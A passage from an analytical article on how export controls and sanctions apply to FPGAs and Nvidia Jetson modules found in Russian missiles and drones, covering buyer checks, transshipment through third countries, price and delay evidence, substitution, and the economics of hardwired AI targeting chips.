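The older limits on FPGAs do not cover many missile parts either. The FPGA in the Kh-101's flight-control computer has only 240 pins, so it cannot reach the limit of 700 inputs and outputs, and chips of its generation had no fast serial links.

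Governments therefore also restrict who can buy a chip and for what use. In 2020 the United States tightened its licence requirements for military buyers in Russia, China and Venezuela. These rules still allowed civilian sales, so suppliers had to find out who the real user was. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, suppliers no longer had to make this distinction for Russia, because an embargo covered every FPGA, whatever its speed and whoever the buyer. The main difficulty now is identifying buyers in third countries who will send the chips on.

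The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan keep a joint high-priority list of goods that Russia wants for its weapons, arranged by customs code. In 2024 it had 50 codes, and the top group covered integrated circuits of all speeds. A customs officer or bank can use the list to decide which shipments to question without knowing anything about total processing performance (TPP). But the codes are very broad, so most of the trade they cover is innocent. War & Sanctions also recommends that contracts bind resellers and that makers investigate whenever one of their parts is found in a weapon.

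Checks on buyers are expensive. The Insider describes a foreign company with no Russian ties that ordered Altera FPGAs at $4,000 or more each. Two or three people came to inspect its premises even when it wanted only a few chips. Inspecting every school or factory that buys a Jetson would cost too much.

Even expensive chips reached Russia. The Insider's customs data show at least $216 million of Xilinx products and $120 million of Altera products entering the country in the first two years of the full-scale war. In February 2023 a Russian company imported American boards through Uzbekistan, each with an FPGA worth more than $80,000. Some cargoes had the same declared weight entering and leaving Uzbekistan, which suggests that nobody had repacked them. AMD says it stopped all sales to Russia immediately after the invasion, and the data don't show that it knew where these chips were going.

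Jetson modules can also arrive inside another product. The V2U's computer is a Leetop A203, a Chinese device built around a Jetson Orin. Nvidia may know that Leetop bought the module but not who bought the finished computer.

### Price, delay and substitution

Sanctions have made chips harder to buy. One Russian businessman told The Insider that eight out of ten attempts to pay through Chinese banks failed, even though the goods were legal. A seller in China told another businessman to come in person with suitcases of cash. These accounts are evidence of higher costs and risks, but they don't include an average mark-up. The civilian price of Jetsons has also risen by 50% to 100%, according to a July 2026 forum post, *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, so a high price in Russia may have little to do with sanctions. Doubling the price of a module adds only a few hundred dollars to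 the cost of a missile.

The evidence on delay is more direct, because many chips carry a date. The European Conservative's *Western Microchips Found in Russia's New Geran-5 Drone* reports that a Geran-5 that Ukraine shot down in January 2026 contained a chip made in September 2025, about four months earlier. This is only one chip, and the other one with a confirmed date was almost two years old, but it shows that Russia is not relying only on stocks from before the war.

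The total number of foreign components reaching Russia is harder to establish. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, gave The Kyiv Independent a rough estimate of 2.2 million for 2025. But Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 32,000 Shahed-type drones that year, by The Kyiv Independent's count. At 97 foreign parts each, those drones alone would need 3.1 million. Either many of the drones contain fewer foreign parts, or the estimate leaves out many components, perhaps including chips that arrive already mounted on boards.

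Russia makes few substitutes of its own. The Insider found that one Russian manufacturer offered two FPGA models and another offered three, all roughly comparable to the simplest American ones. Chinese suppliers are the more realistic alternative, and the Ukrainian database lists Gowin, a Chinese FPGA company, among the makers of recovered parts. Yet the upgraded Geran-2 has a Xilinx FPGA in place of chips from a Chinese institute. Litnarovych suggests that its makers wanted something more reliable. If so, they still preferred American FPGAs in 2025 and could get them.

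Changing supplier also takes engineering work, because the weapon's designers have to rebuild and test the circuit for a new FPGA, or port the Jetson's software to a Chinese module. But a small vision model is much easier to port than a large language model. Programmability lets a weapons maker use a civilian module, and also lets it switch to a different one if it can't get the first.

### Could weapons use hardwired models?

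Weapons already contain ASICs for fixed jobs such as receiving satellite-navigation signals. None of these teardowns describes a chip with an AI model built into its circuit, so the rest of this section is projection.

A hardwired chip would be cheaper to make and use less power. Suppose a Jetson costs $400, while a hardwired chip for recognising targets costs $10 million to develop and $50 to make. The hardwired chip would be cheaper overall after about 28,600 units. Russia would reach that number in 11 months if it put one in every Shahed at the 2025 rate, but would need almost 48 years if it put them in Kh-101s instead. Hardwiring therefore makes sense only for drones that a country fires in very large numbers.

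Even then, the model might go out of date first. If Ukraine changed its camouflage or decoys after six months and the model stopped working well, the chips would have saved only $5.6 million by then, and the maker would need another design. Changing only two of the chip's layers, as Taalas does, would reduce the cost of the next version, but the drones already built would keep the old model. The developers could load new weights onto a Jetson the same evening.

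With hardwired chips, export controls would need to catch orders at foundries instead of sales in shops. Russia couldn't buy such a chip as a robotics part, so somebody would have to have it made. A foundry might notice an unusual order from an unknown company, although a small vision chip could pass for a security-camera component, and an older factory might be able to make it. If the foundry failed to notice, one order could supply enough chips for a year's drones.

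If an enemy recovered a drone's hardwired chip and found an object that it reliably misclassified as a target, the same decoy would work against every drone with that chip. Because the chip can't be reprogrammed, the weakness would remain until the chips were replaced.
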